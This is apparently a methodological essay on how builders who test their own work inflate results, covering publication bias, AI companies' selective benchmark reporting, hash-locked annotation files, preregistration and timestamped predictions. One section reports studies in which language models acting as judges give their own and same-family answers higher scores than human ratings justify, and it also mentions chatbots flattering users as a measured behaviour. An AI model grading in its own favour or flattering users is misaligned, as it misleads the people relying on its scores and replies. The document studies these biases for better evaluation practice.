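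Publication can also produce a gap when every team is honest. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as its rival, and each test measures its lead with a normally distributed random error whose standard deviation σ is two points. Half of the teams that try it will see a positive lead. If only those teams publish, the average published lead is

σ√(2/π) ≈ 1.6 points

and later tests by other people will average zero. Boulesteix and Eugster imagine ten teams that have the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing, one gets a lucky result, and one adjusts the method until it wins. Readers see two papers, both favourable, and only one of those teams did anything to favour its method.

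Selective publication could explain the whole gap that Buchka and colleagues found. If each new method had a 64.3% chance of winning a fair comparison and makers published only their wins, the makers' papers would show a success rate of 100%. The study's paired design rules out progress as the explanation, but not selective publication or skill.

The violence-prediction studies can't settle whether a publication filter explains the authorship effect, although they include theses, reports and conference papers as well as journal articles. Singh and colleagues found the effect in the journal articles, as we would expect with such a filter. But only two of the designers' 12 samples came from outside journals, which is far too few to show that the effect is absent there.

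A method's makers and outsiders may also test it in different settings. A method developed for one kind of data may do worse on another, even if nobody chose the first kind to make the method look good. Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*. They used two pairs of methods, one for grouping cancer patients by molecular data and the other for finding genes whose activity differs between conditions, and tested each method in the way the makers of the other method in its pair had chosen.

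The makers of two methods for grouping cancer patients, PINSPlus and NEMO, had chosen very different test designs, either of which a reviewer could accept. The PINSPlus team used 36 data sets and three rival methods, while the NEMO team used ten complete data sets and nine rivals. Only one rival appeared in both papers, and the PINSPlus team let it divide patients into at most five groups, while the NEMO team allowed up to 15. The PINSPlus team judged success by whether the groups differed in survival, and the NEMO team also counted differences in other clinical measurements.

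NEMO's makers added its results to a comparison of its rivals that they had already published, so they could no longer weaken the rivals to help NEMO. But they knew the data sets and the scores to beat, so they could still have tuned NEMO to those data sets.

Nießl and colleagues reproduced the original results and then tested each method under the other team's study design, choosing any new settings before they saw how the methods performed. Three of the four methods did worse after the swap. The researchers changed the data sets, the competing methods and the performance measures separately, and traced the drop mainly to the data sets.

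This is the best evidence of the three on causes, because the same people ran every test and changed one component at a time. It suggests that, for these methods, poor testing of rival methods was not the main problem. But performance may have dropped on new data because the makers had picked data sets on which their method did well, tuned the method to those data sets, or built it for patients like those in them. Nießl and colleagues conclude that differences in expertise and field of application may contribute alongside the makers' stake.

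Four methods are also too few to show how large the effect typically is. Nießl and colleagues could include only papers with public code that still ran, which excluded most of the papers they considered. Researchers who share working code may be more careful than average, so the drop could be larger for other methods.

### What AI companies choose to show

AI companies test their own models and announce the scores. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% in only one release. A few were widely used, such as the science test GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2025.

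Readers can mistake these figures for a measure of exaggeration. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each model leads on 10 of 20 benchmarks. Each company announces only the 10 on which its model leads. Every published score is accurate, yet both companies appear to have won every test. Only one company reports each benchmark, so readers can't compare the models.

A benchmark used by only one company also does not prove that the company was hiding anything. The releases include image, audio and video models as well as text models, and these need different tests. Some benchmarks were new in 2025, and other developers may not have had time to adopt them. Baack and colleagues also looked only at announcements and company blogs, and companies may report further results in technical documents called model cards. The study's figures do support the narrower claim that announcements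 are a poor basis for comparing models, and they fit the view that companies select benchmarks that make their models look good.

Companies also increasingly employ the people who write the tests. Across all highlighted benchmarks, 43.9% of authors worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For those published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%. An author in industry may work for a competitor of the company that highlights the benchmark, so these shares don't show how often companies use their own tests.

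To measure how inflated a company's score is, an outsider would have to run the same version of the model on the same questions and compare scores. The outsider would also need to know the company's prompt, its tools and the number of attempts it allowed. Without those details, a lower score could mean that the company exaggerated or that the outsider used the model less effectively. Differences in skill cause the same problem in comparisons of biology software.

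### When the builder is a model

Language models now write test questions and grade answers, and they may do both for tests they also take. Even without a career incentive, a model may write questions that happen to suit its abilities and give higher scores to answers written in its own style.

Chen and Liu (2026) checked for the first of these effects in *SemVerBench*, a benchmark of 240 questions about whether a given software version satisfies a written rule, such as "at least 2.0 but below 3". Sixty items come from official test suites, and Claude, GPT and Gemini each proposed 60 more, given the same request for hard cases. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers and used two independently written programs to find the correct ones, keeping an item only when both programs agreed. No model's judgement could therefore affect the scoring, so any advantage had to come from the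 choice of items.

| Model tested | Accuracy on its own family's items | Accuracy on the other two families' items | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.0% | 86.9% | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 84.4% | 81.7% | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4% | 74.7% | +4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 74.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 72.2% | +8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 83.9% | −13.9 |

None of the five positive gaps is statistically significant, and the only significant gap, Gemini's, is a disadvantage (p = 0.02). Chen and Liu conclude there is no significant self-favouritism. But with 60 items on one side and 120 on the other, a gap has to reach roughly 12 points to be significant, so the check could easily have missed an advantage of five or even ten points.

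A simpler explanation, that Gemini's items are harder, could also account for most of the table, including Gemini's apparent disadvantage. Suppose that no model has any advantage on its own items, and that Gemini's items are 14 points harder than the rest for every model. Gemini would then score 14 points lower on its own items, and every other model would score seven points higher on its own, because Gemini's items make up half of the set used for comparison. The actual gaps for the other five models average 5.8 points, which is close to that figure. Comparing all six models' scores on each family's items separately would help to show whether difficulty explains the gaps.

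Grading gives a model more room for favouritism, because it involves judgement. If a model gives its own answers higher marks, they may simply be better. *Play Favorites* describes a statistical method for separating the two possibilities, using people's ratings of the same answers as a reference. In simplified form, the model is

judge's score = *a* + *b* × human score + *g* × own + error

where "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 if it did not. The constant *a* allows for a lenient or strict judge, and *b* for how closely the judge follows the human ratings. The self-bias is *g*, the extra credit a judge gives its own answer over another model's answer that people rated equally good. With *a* = 0, *b* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.25, a judge would give 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to someone else's when people had rated both at 0.5.

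The researchers had nine models answer 596 prompts and then grade all the answers on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people also rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family, so replacing a judge with another model from the same family would not remove the problem.

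The effects were small, but so were the differences between the models. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, and a difference of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about the size of the self-bias. A builder who used one of these two models to judge both could get the ranking wrong because of self-bias alone.

The estimates depend on how well the human ratings capture quality. All three raters gave the same rating 81% of the time, but their agreement was low once corrected for chance, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28. If a judge's answers are better in ways that the raters missed, the method will count some of that real quality as self-bias. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the human ratings with scores from models in a family excluded from the comparison. All nine models are now several generations old, so the findings show that self-bias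 can occur and how to measure it, but not how large it is in current models.

When human ratings exist, a builder can use them to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it from the judge's scores. When they don't, the researchers suggest using a panel of judges from several model families.

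## Freezing the annotation set before analysis

Builders who have to test their own work can at least commit to not changing the labels once they know the results. Blind labelling keeps expectations from influencing the labels during annotation, and a freeze guards against changes afterwards, when the team can see which labels would help.

Clinical trials have long frozen their data before analysis. Staff enter patients' results in a database, query odd values and correct errors, usually without knowing patients' treatments. When no queries remain, they lock the database so that nobody can edit it. The statisticians receive the list of who received which treatment, and compare the groups, only after the lock. Anyone who wants to reopen the database has to give a reason and leave a record.

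### The procedure

For a corpus, the equivalent procedure has eight steps:

1. Pilot the codebook on items that will not enter the analysis, and revise it until annotators apply it consistently.
2. Fix the codebook and give it a version number.
3. Label every item under that version, blind where possible.
4. Settle disagreements by a rule chosen beforehand, such as a majority vote, and keep each person's original labels.
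5. Lock the file by saving a read-only copy with one row per item, including items that annotators found unreadable or could not decide.
6. Record the file's hash and send it to someone outside the team.
7. Write the analysis plan, which names the main comparison, the exclusions, the thresholds and the statistical test.
8. Join the labels to the variable of interest, such as the name of the model that wrote each transcript, and run the plan.

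The pilot items have to stay out of the analysis because the team has fitted the codebook to them. When a language model does the labelling, the items used to develop its prompt have to stay out for the same reason. *Using a large language model (ChatGPT) to assess risk of bias*, by Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025) at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health, is a protocol for testing whether ChatGPT judges the quality of medical trials as human reviewers do. According to the researchers' account in *From COVID Crisis to ChatGPT*, they planned to draw 100 trials, develop the best prompt they could on 25 of them, and estimate agreement only on the other 75. If the finished prompt agreed with the reviewers on 92% of the 25 tuning trials and 72% of the new ones, pooling all 100 would give 77%, which is five points too high.

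Evaluators who use an AI annotator need to freeze its prompt and settings as well as the labels, because they could otherwise change the prompt and generate a new set of labels in minutes.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the contents of a file. A common type, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Changing a single label in a file of 100,000 changes the whole hash, just as the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the original. Resaving a spreadsheet can change its hash even when no label has changed, so plain text is a safer format.

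A hash kept only in the team's notes proves little, because the team could change the labels, compute a new hash and discard the old one. Step 6 therefore involves an outsider, who can also confirm the date.

The team can write the analysis plan as late as just before the join, but writing it earlier, even before labelling, is safer. The one advantage of waiting is that the team can see how common each label is overall and merge categories that are too rare to analyse, without knowing which group the merger favours.

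### What a freeze prevents

Once the file is locked, a team that dislikes its result can no longer relabel borderline items or drop awkward ones unnoticed. Suppose two chatbots each flatter the user in 100 of 500 transcripts, and the team discards 20 of the second chatbot's flattering transcripts as too ambiguous to count. The second chatbot's rate falls from 20% to 16.7%, so the chatbots now appear to differ. Each exclusion might be defensible on its own, but if the locked file has all 1,000 rows, a reader can see that 20 are missing from the analysis and that all 20 had the same label.

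Freezing the annotation set also fixes the sample size. A team that tests for a difference after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false positive, compared with 5% if it tests once at the end.

Freezing the annotation set does not correct labels that were already biased when the team locked them. The hopeful reader who found a six-point gap between two identical chatbots would have found the same gap under a freeze, and the hash would still have been valid.

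### Good records of weak labels

In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, which screens text for hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system. Their corpus has 5,000 records, each labelled malicious or benign. The labels were weak, but they kept unusually good records of the evaluation. They published the corpus's SHA-256 hash, named the exact code version, and released the system's decision on every record, along with scripts that recompute their counts and percentages.

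From those records, the researchers found errors that a summary would have hidden. The system's documentation gives a score at which it blocks a text, but without the optional review stage, that rule blocked nothing after the 48th text in the run. The researchers could confirm this because the corpus happens to contain many duplicates, and in 13 groups of identical texts the decision depended on when the text arrived. The released code also contained four possible values for another threshold. The researchers used the recorded scores to work out which one had applied, and it was not the one in the deployment files.

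The labels, however, came from the collections and templates that supplied the texts, and nobody annotated the texts independently. When the researchers read eight texts that the system had flagged despite their benign labels, they found that one was plainly malicious and had been mislabeled.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had also tuned the system's thresholds on the same corpus. The development notes give conflicting accounts of how, but none mentions outside data. They therefore describe every figure in the paper as a measurement on development data, not a held-out estimate. The hash identifies the test set exactly, but it can't show whether the builder had already fitted the system to it.

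Freezing the records also leaves a team free to choose how to analyze them. CASCADE can allow a text, block it or refer it to a person. Without its review stage, the system raises false alarms on 11.70% of benign texts if referrals count as alarms, and on 1.51% if only blocks count. Both figures come from the same locked file, so a team that had not written its analysis plan before looking at the data could report whichever it preferred.

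### Labelling that continues after the first analysis

Teams often want more labels after seeing the first results, and by then the annotators may know what to look for. Zamaraeva and colleagues labelled their 1,000 "rather than" passages in two batches of 500, and analysed the first before labelling the second. To check whether this had affected their results, they recomputed them within each batch.

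The difference between years remains when only the first batch is counted. A1 found 11.5% of that batch's 2026 uses annoying and none of its 143 uses from 2019. But the link between A1's annoyance and "we" as the subject of the sentence appeared only in the second batch. Among 2026 passages in that batch, "we" was the subject in 41% of the uses that annoyed A1 and 13% of those A1 found legitimate, compared with 17% and 12% in the first batch.

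The percentages correspond to about 7 of 41 annoying uses in the first batch and 19 of 46 in the second. In a single comparison, a difference that large would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred tries. But the researchers compared about ten such patterns for each of two annotators, which makes the difference less striking.

Analysing the first batch may have changed what A1 noticed. But the pattern was barely present in that batch, so A1 had little reason to start looking for "we". The pattern also recurred in a later set that mixed real papers with papers written by GPT models, at 29% against 9%. This makes a fluke less likely, but A1 labelled that set later still, so a lasting change in A1's attention remains possible. The batches also differed in content. The second had a larger share of 2026 passages, and all 100 passages from the papers that used the phrase most were in the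 first. The difference between batches therefore doesn't prove that the analysis contaminated the later labels.

Other findings are safer because they don't depend on the second batch. For example, annoying uses contained stronger praise for the preferred alternative and stronger disparagement of the rejected one than legitimate uses did, and for A1 this difference was almost the same size in both batches. A team that plans to label in stages should lock each batch separately, so that readers can go back to the labels made before anyone had seen a result.

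### Correcting a frozen file

The obvious objection to freezing the annotations is that it preserves mistakes. Annotators do mislabel items, and it would be unreasonable to publish a number the team knows is wrong.

The team can correct label errors found after the freeze through a dated amendment. It leaves the locked file unchanged and creates a second version, with its own hash and a list of every changed label and the reason for the change. It reports the main result from both versions so that readers can see how much the corrections matter. A gap that shrinks from 6 points to 5.5 depends little on them. If the gap grows from 1 point to 6, most of it comes from the corrections, and readers can examine them one by one.

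Checking only one kind of apparent error can bias an amendment to the frozen labels. The eight texts that Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş read were all apparent false alarms, so correcting labels from that pool could only make the system look better. An amendment is more trustworthy if it comes from checking a random sample of all the labels, or from an outsider who doesn't know which corrections would favor the system.

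Amendments can also go in the published paper. The first version of the CASCADE paper reported one component's results as the whole system's. The second version corrected that but contained other mistakes, including a claim that one stage of the system had never raised an alarm. The third version identifies and corrects these errors, and replaces both earlier versions.

### Whether registering a plan changes results

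Preregistration extends the freeze to the whole study. Researchers publicly record their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before they collect any data. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that in a registered report, the journal also reviews the plan before data collection and promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the agreed methods. Later changes must be minor and need an editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

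Zamaraeva and colleagues had the impression that "rather than" was less annoying in papers that apply language technology to another field, such as medicine, than in papers about the technology itself. They fixed a test of this prediction before anyone had sorted the papers by field. The prediction failed. A2's labels showed a significant difference in the opposite direction, with 14% of uses annoying in papers from other fields and 8% in the core ones. Since they had not predicted that result, they treat it as a hypothesis to test on new labels. If they had not fixed the test in advance, they could easily have thought of an explanation for the result and presented it as a finding.

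Preregistered studies report fewer positive results than ordinary ones. *Preregistration in practice* summarises three comparisons in psychology. In the first, 44% of results were positive in registered reports and 96% in ordinary papers. The other two combined registered reports with other preregistered studies, and found 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. One of these two also found a median effect of 0.16 in the preregistered studies, against 0.36 in the ordinary ones. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* gives figures that match the first comparison, from 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles, and treats them as evidence that the format eliminates publication bias.

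That may be too strong. Journals publish registered reports with disappointing results, and a fixed plan stops authors from trying analyses until one is significant. But researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, and none of these comparisons randomly assigned studies to a format.

Parapsychology offers an unusual check, because most scientists think there are no psychic powers to find. If they are right, about 5% of tests for such powers should be significant by chance. *Registered reports*, a study of early examples of the format in that field, compared 25 registered papers with 35 ordinary ones. In the registered papers, 8.4% of 131 tests were significant (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 16.8%), which is compatible with chance. In the ordinary papers, 28.4% of 232 tests were. Some of the papers examined other questions, but differences in topic did not explain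 the gap. This is good evidence that a fixed plan and guaranteed publication together remove many false positives, though it can't separate their effects. Freezing the labels fixes only part of the plan and doesn't guarantee publication.

Plans also fail to constrain researchers if nobody checks them. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 preregistered studies published in *Psychological Science*. All but two departed from their plans, and only one disclosed all its departures. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only four papers, or 28% of the sample, either kept to the plan or disclosed every change. Undisclosed changes were about equally common in every section except the procedure, where only one paper had any.

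Departing from a plan isn't misconduct, and *Comparing dream to reality* points out that sticking to a flawed plan would be bad statistical judgement. But authors have reasons not to disclose deviations. In *Registered report*, a survey of researchers' experiences with preregistration, about 45% of those who had never preregistered a study feared that a deviation would damage their credibility. Among those who had, 17% said they had run into this problem. If readers treat every amendment as an admission of wrongdoing, undisclosed changes become more likely.

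### Preregistration in AI evaluation

AI research has been slow to adopt preregistration. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that the field's publication venues do not require it. The Norwegian team found that while it was following its published protocol, other groups published studies of the same question, generally without a plan fixed in advance. Some reported excellent agreement between language models and human reviewers, and others reported the opposite. The team suspects that the results differ partly because groups changed their methods after seeing the data. It also points out that publishing a protocol reveals researchers' plans to their competitors.

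Practice was beginning to change in 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI evaluations, includes a question on whether the developers publicly registered their design before building the evaluation. In *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of a system that writes and revises personalised content, the researchers fixed the data, scoring rules and stopping criteria in advance, limited the number of changes they could make to the system, and kept every failed attempt. They also ruled that results from a later version tuned on formal test data they had already seen would not count as fresh confirmation.

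The registered protocol for *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, has a timestamp from before the paper was posted, and the paper lists its deviations from the plan. This shows that the plan came before publication, but doesn't by itself show that it came before the results.

A registered plan can allow for changes in a fast-moving field. *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)*, a protocol by Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues (2026), describes how to compare AI tools for reviewing medical evidence with an all-human process. The protocol lets the researchers add or remove tools after interim analyses without restarting the study.

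Vaccaro (2026) argues in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* that an experiment's low cost makes registration more necessary, because a researcher can run one version after another until something works. This answers the objection that registering an experiment is pointless when it costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds to run. To show the danger, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 ways of testing whether an irrelevant number sways a language model's estimates. Depending on the version, the models appeared strongly swayed, unaffected, or pushed in the opposite direction.

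A researcher could still try hundreds of versions and register only the one that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore includes questions about how many prompts and models the researcher tried during piloting, and whether the early results shaped the hypotheses. These questions make honest researchers think about their answers, but they don't prevent lying.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a remedy that depends less on the researcher's honesty. When a language model is the annotator, the researcher registers the prompt, the settings, the test and a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher then uses the first qualifying model released after registration, so they can't have tuned the prompt on it.

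They tried this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-written, when presumably none were. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days of eating had fewer calories, when the second day was lower only about half the time. The researchers ran 11 set-ups on 20 models, and counted a set-up as producing a false result if it moved the answer at least three percentage points in the direction a biased researcher would want. When a set-up produced a false result on one model, it failed to produce one on the next model 73.9% of the time on the first task and 72.7% on the second. The researchers also preregistered a test of their method on the first qualifying model to appear afterwards. Of the seven set-ups that had produced false results on the previous model, six did not produce one on the new model.

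So more than a quarter of the false results in the main comparison survived the change of model. The calorie task may also make the method look better than it is, because its three-point threshold is low. With 100 pairs of days, the rate would have to reach 59% to be statistically significant, so some of the blocked results may have been small fluctuations that would have disappeared anyway. The remedy also works only when the model is a measuring instrument. A team studying how often a particular chatbot flatters its users can replace the model that does the labelling, but it can't replace the chatbot with its successor.

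## Dating observations made before the study

Builders have usually read part of the corpus before they write an analysis plan, because they needed to read some of it to write the codebook. Suppose a builder reads 40 transcripts and gets the impression that the chatbot often tells users that other people don't understand them. A year later, the builder's paper reports that this is common. Readers will want to know whether the builder predicted the pattern and then confirmed it, or saw it first and then described it. The builder may sincerely misremember, because learning a result changes people's memory of what they expected.

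### Remembered predictions

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome, once it is known, as more predictable than it was. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, measured its effect on memory. In 1972, before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, they asked students in Israel to give a probability to each of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trip, they asked the students, without having warned them, to recall those probabilities, or to reconstruct them if they had forgotten. The students also said which outcomes they believed had happened.

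For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to recall higher probabilities than they had given. The share was 67% when two weeks separated the two sessions and 84% when three to six months did, though that difference could just about be chance. The bias was weaker for events students believed had not happened, where 57% tended to recall lower probabilities than they had given.

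Based on a line fitted to the median answers, students who had given an event a 20% chance typically recalled giving it about 61% if they thought it had happened, and about 20% if they thought it had not.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper), Fischhoff found that people judged an outcome more likely when they were told it had happened. Students read a short passage about a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Over 24 such comparisons, most of which used a false outcome, being told an outcome raised the probability students gave it by 10.8 points on average. Fischhoff asked another group to answer as they would have done without knowing the outcome, and their figures were still 9.2 points too high.

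Knowing the outcome also changed which details seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this detail's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who knew no outcome rated it at 4.28. Similarly, a builder who rereads old notes after the analysis may notice the one remark that predicted the result and overlook ten that suggested a different one.

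Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 people and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, which covers a related experiment on how people judge scientific findings, lists one replication, which succeeded with 608 people and an effect of 0.40. The size of the bias in short written stories is therefore uncertain, but a builder is more like Nixon's observers, who had made real predictions and had months to forget them.

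A builder's memory may start to shift before anyone has counted anything. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, 2023) reports that people misremember their estimates even when they have learned only about other objects of the same kind. Reading more transcripts might similarly distort a builder's memory of what the first 40 suggested.

Intending to avoid hindsight bias offers little protection against it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might. A note written at the time helps with this more than memory does. None of these experiments tested whether researchers who keep such notes reach sounder conclusions.

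### Hypotheses that follow the results

Kerr (1998) coined the term HARKing, "hypothesizing after the results are known", for presenting a hypothesis that came from the results as though the researcher had held it beforehand. Kerr cites survey data suggesting that at least some forms of HARKing are widespread and that researchers widely consider them inappropriate. Because hindsight bias can distort memory, some researchers who do this probably believe they held the hypothesis before seeing the results.

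Rubin (2022), in *The Costs of HARKing*, defends the practice by arguing against the twelve costs that Kerr attributed to it. This defence has some merit, because the transcripts are the same whenever someone thought of the hypothesis, and a reader who has the corpus can check how well the two fit. But the reader also needs the date to know whether the hypothesis could have failed. If a builder wrote it to describe 40 transcripts, it was sure to fit them, so those transcripts can't also be used to test it.

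### Counting the first transcripts twice

Suppose the builder saw the pattern in 12 of the first 40 transcripts and then finds it in 26 of the other 260. The rate is 12.7% across all 300 transcripts (38 of 300), but 10% in the 260 alone.

The fresh figure is the one to report, because the early rate is likely to be too high even if every label is correct. The builder noticed the pattern because it was frequent in the first 40. If it had appeared in only two of them, the builder would probably have noticed and written about something else.

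Let *n* be the number of early items, *N* the size of the whole corpus, *s* the rate in the early items and *p* the rate in the fresh ones. Pooling raises the reported rate above the fresh one by

(*n*/*N*)(*s* − *p*)

Here that is (40/300) × (0.30 − 0.10), or about 2.7 points. In a corpus of 3,000 it would be only about 0.3 points.

A difference of 2.7 points can change the conclusion. Suppose the team already knows, from a very large sample, that an older chatbot shows the pattern in 9% of transcripts. The pooled rate is 2.2 standard errors above 9%, which most researchers would call significant, but the fresh rate is 0.6 standard errors above it, which they would attribute to chance. Leaving out the early transcripts reduces precision only slightly, since the standard error on a rate of 10% rises from 1.7 to 1.9 points.

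Luck may not fully explain the drop from 30% to 10%. If the true rate were 10% throughout, a particular pattern would appear in 12 or more of 40 transcripts only about once in 2,600 tries. A reader who is open to hundreds of possible patterns is much more likely to find such a coincidence, but the builder should also check whether the early transcripts came from a different source, or whether the label became stricter once they defined it properly.

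The test material should also be independent of the material that prompted the observation. The delusion corpus comes from only 19 people, and each person's messages will be similar from day to day, so a pattern noticed in one participant's logs needs to be tested on other participants. If the builder has already read everything, as with a single long conversation, the finding remains a hypothesis until somebody collects more material.

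### What to write down

A useful record separates what the builder saw from what the builder expects. The entry for this example might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Number and date | Entry 7, 3 March |
| Observation | The chatbot tells the user that other people do not understand them |
| Where | 12 of the first 40 transcripts, with the identifier of each |
| Material read so far | Transcripts 1 to 40 in full, nothing from 41 to 300 |
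| Prediction | Annotators who don't know about this entry will find the pattern in 20% to 40% of transcripts 41 to 300 |
| What would count against it | A rate below 15% |

A rate of 10% counts as a failure under the standard set in this entry. Without the entry, the same builder could look at 26 cases in 260 and feel that the impression had been right. The list of identifiers also lets the team remove exactly the transcripts that suggested the idea.

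The record should include hunches that the study did not confirm. If the study confirmed only one of a builder's 20 hunches, readers should judge that one differently from a confirmed hunch that was the builder's only one.

### Showing that the date is real

A builder who only wants to correct their own memory can use a notebook, but to convince a sceptic they need evidence of the date from someone else. The simplest way to get it is to post the text in a public registry, like those researchers use to preregister analysis plans, which stores it and its date outside the builder's control.

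But the builder may have to keep the text secret for a while, for example because annotators who read the prediction would no longer be blind. The builder can then publish a hash of the text and reveal the text later. The builder should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and reveal the string with the text. Otherwise, an annotator could hash the most likely predictions and look for a match.

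Scientists used a cruder version centuries ago. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he revealed that they were an anagram of *ut tensio, sic vis*, his law that a spring's extension is proportional to the force on it. The French Academy of Sciences accepted sealed notes for the same purpose. An anagram can have more than one solution. Kepler, for example, rearranged Galileo's letters about Saturn into a sentence about moons of Mars. In practice, nobody can find a second text that matches a modern hash.

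Anthropic (2026) uses hashes in a public ledger of security flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. Publishing the details at once would help attackers, so each entry begins as a hash and a date, and the company reveals the rest when the disclosure period ends. The date comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than when the company computed or listed the hash, so an outsider who wants independent evidence has to rely on when the hash first appeared in public.

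A timestamp service supplies such evidence directly. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) set out a standard procedure in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, also known as RFC 3161. The builder sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it. The authority never sees the text. It leaves the requester's identity out of the signed record, so builders should put their names and the study's title in the text before hashing it. Readers have to trust that the authority's clock is right and that nobody has stolen its signing key.

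Todd, a Bitcoin developer, built OpenTimestamps to timestamp files without a trusted authority. The service collects file hashes from many users, combines them in pairs into new hashes, and repeats this until one remains. It records that last hash in a transaction on Bitcoin's public ledger, which many independent computers copy and check. Changing any of the original files would change the last hash, so one transaction can timestamp all of them. Each user keeps the short chain of steps that connects their file to the ledger, about 14 steps for 10,000 files.

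The service can be free because one transaction can cover any number of files. Todd estimates that Bitcoin's dates are accurate to within two or three hours in most cases, and almost certainly to within a day. That is accurate enough unless the team plans to look at the results within a few hours of timestamping its observations.

Many builders already keep their notes in Git, a program that records successive versions of files. If the history is private, its dates are weak evidence because, as Microsoft explains, a user can choose both the author date and the commit date when saving a version. Even an honest user can create a misleading record by amending a saved version, since Git's ordinary log still shows the original author date beside the new content. A prediction that the builder tidied up after the analysis could therefore appear under the date of the first draft. The date on which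 a hosting server received the files is better evidence if the builder doesn't run the server.

### What a timestamp cannot show

A timestamp does not show what the text's author had already seen. A builder could analyse all 300 transcripts on Monday, write up the findings as a prediction on Tuesday and get a valid timestamp for it. The entry's statement of what the builder had read so far would be false, and no hash would reveal that.

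The builder can avoid the problem by making predictions about conversations that have not happened yet. Moore and colleagues collected logs over several months. A builder doing the same could timestamp a prediction halfway through and test it only on later conversations. Alternatively, someone else can hold transcripts the builder has not read and release them once the prediction is timestamped.

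A mathematics test from February 2026 shows what sealing can and can't do. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten research questions for AI systems with encrypted answers that had never been online, and said they would release the answers on 13 February. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the results came out early the next morning. The encryption kept the answers from systems that could search the internet, and posting the encrypted answers fixed what the mathematicians considered correct before outsiders sent in solutions.

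But Abouzaid and colleagues had tried roughly 20 questions on leading models before choosing the ten. Their published selection criteria include length and whether an answer already existed, but not whether the models succeeded. Even so, the sealed file can't show how models would have done on the questions left out. It also couldn't settle the marking. An expert still had to judge each attempt, because the mathematicians had set no formal grading scheme and a question may have several correct proofs.

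Vague predictions leave even more to judgement. "The chatbot will treat distressed users differently" is true if it flatters them more or less, writes longer or shorter replies, or refuses more or fewer requests. Before sealing a prediction, a builder can show it to a colleague with a list of possible results and ask which ones would confirm it. If the colleague accepts most of the list, or has to ask what the builder meant, the prediction needs rewriting.

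A builder can also seal many predictions and open only the ones that came true. If 14 independent predictions each have a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Sealing predictions that contradict each other improves the odds further. Todd describes a person who timestamps two conflicting versions of a chat log and later produces whichever is convenient. Someone who seals all 1,024 possible combinations of ten yes-or-no results is certain to have one that matches, and a free timestamp service lets them do this at little expense.

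The remedy is a public, numbered list whose entries the builder must reveal by stated dates, whatever the results. Readers can then compare the number of successes with the number of attempts. One success among the 14 predictions would be almost no evidence, while three or more would happen by luck only about 3% of the time. Withdrawn entries should stay on the list, as they do in Anthropic's ledger, which marks them as withdrawn and keeps their hashes and dates. If each new entry also contains the hash of the previous one, the builder can't remove an entry from the middle without breaking the chain.

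A builder could still secretly keep several lists and publish the best one. That becomes harder if the builder announces the list's address before collecting the corpus, for example in a funding application or when recruiting participants, because people outside the team then know which list to check.

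## Adversarial passes against positive results

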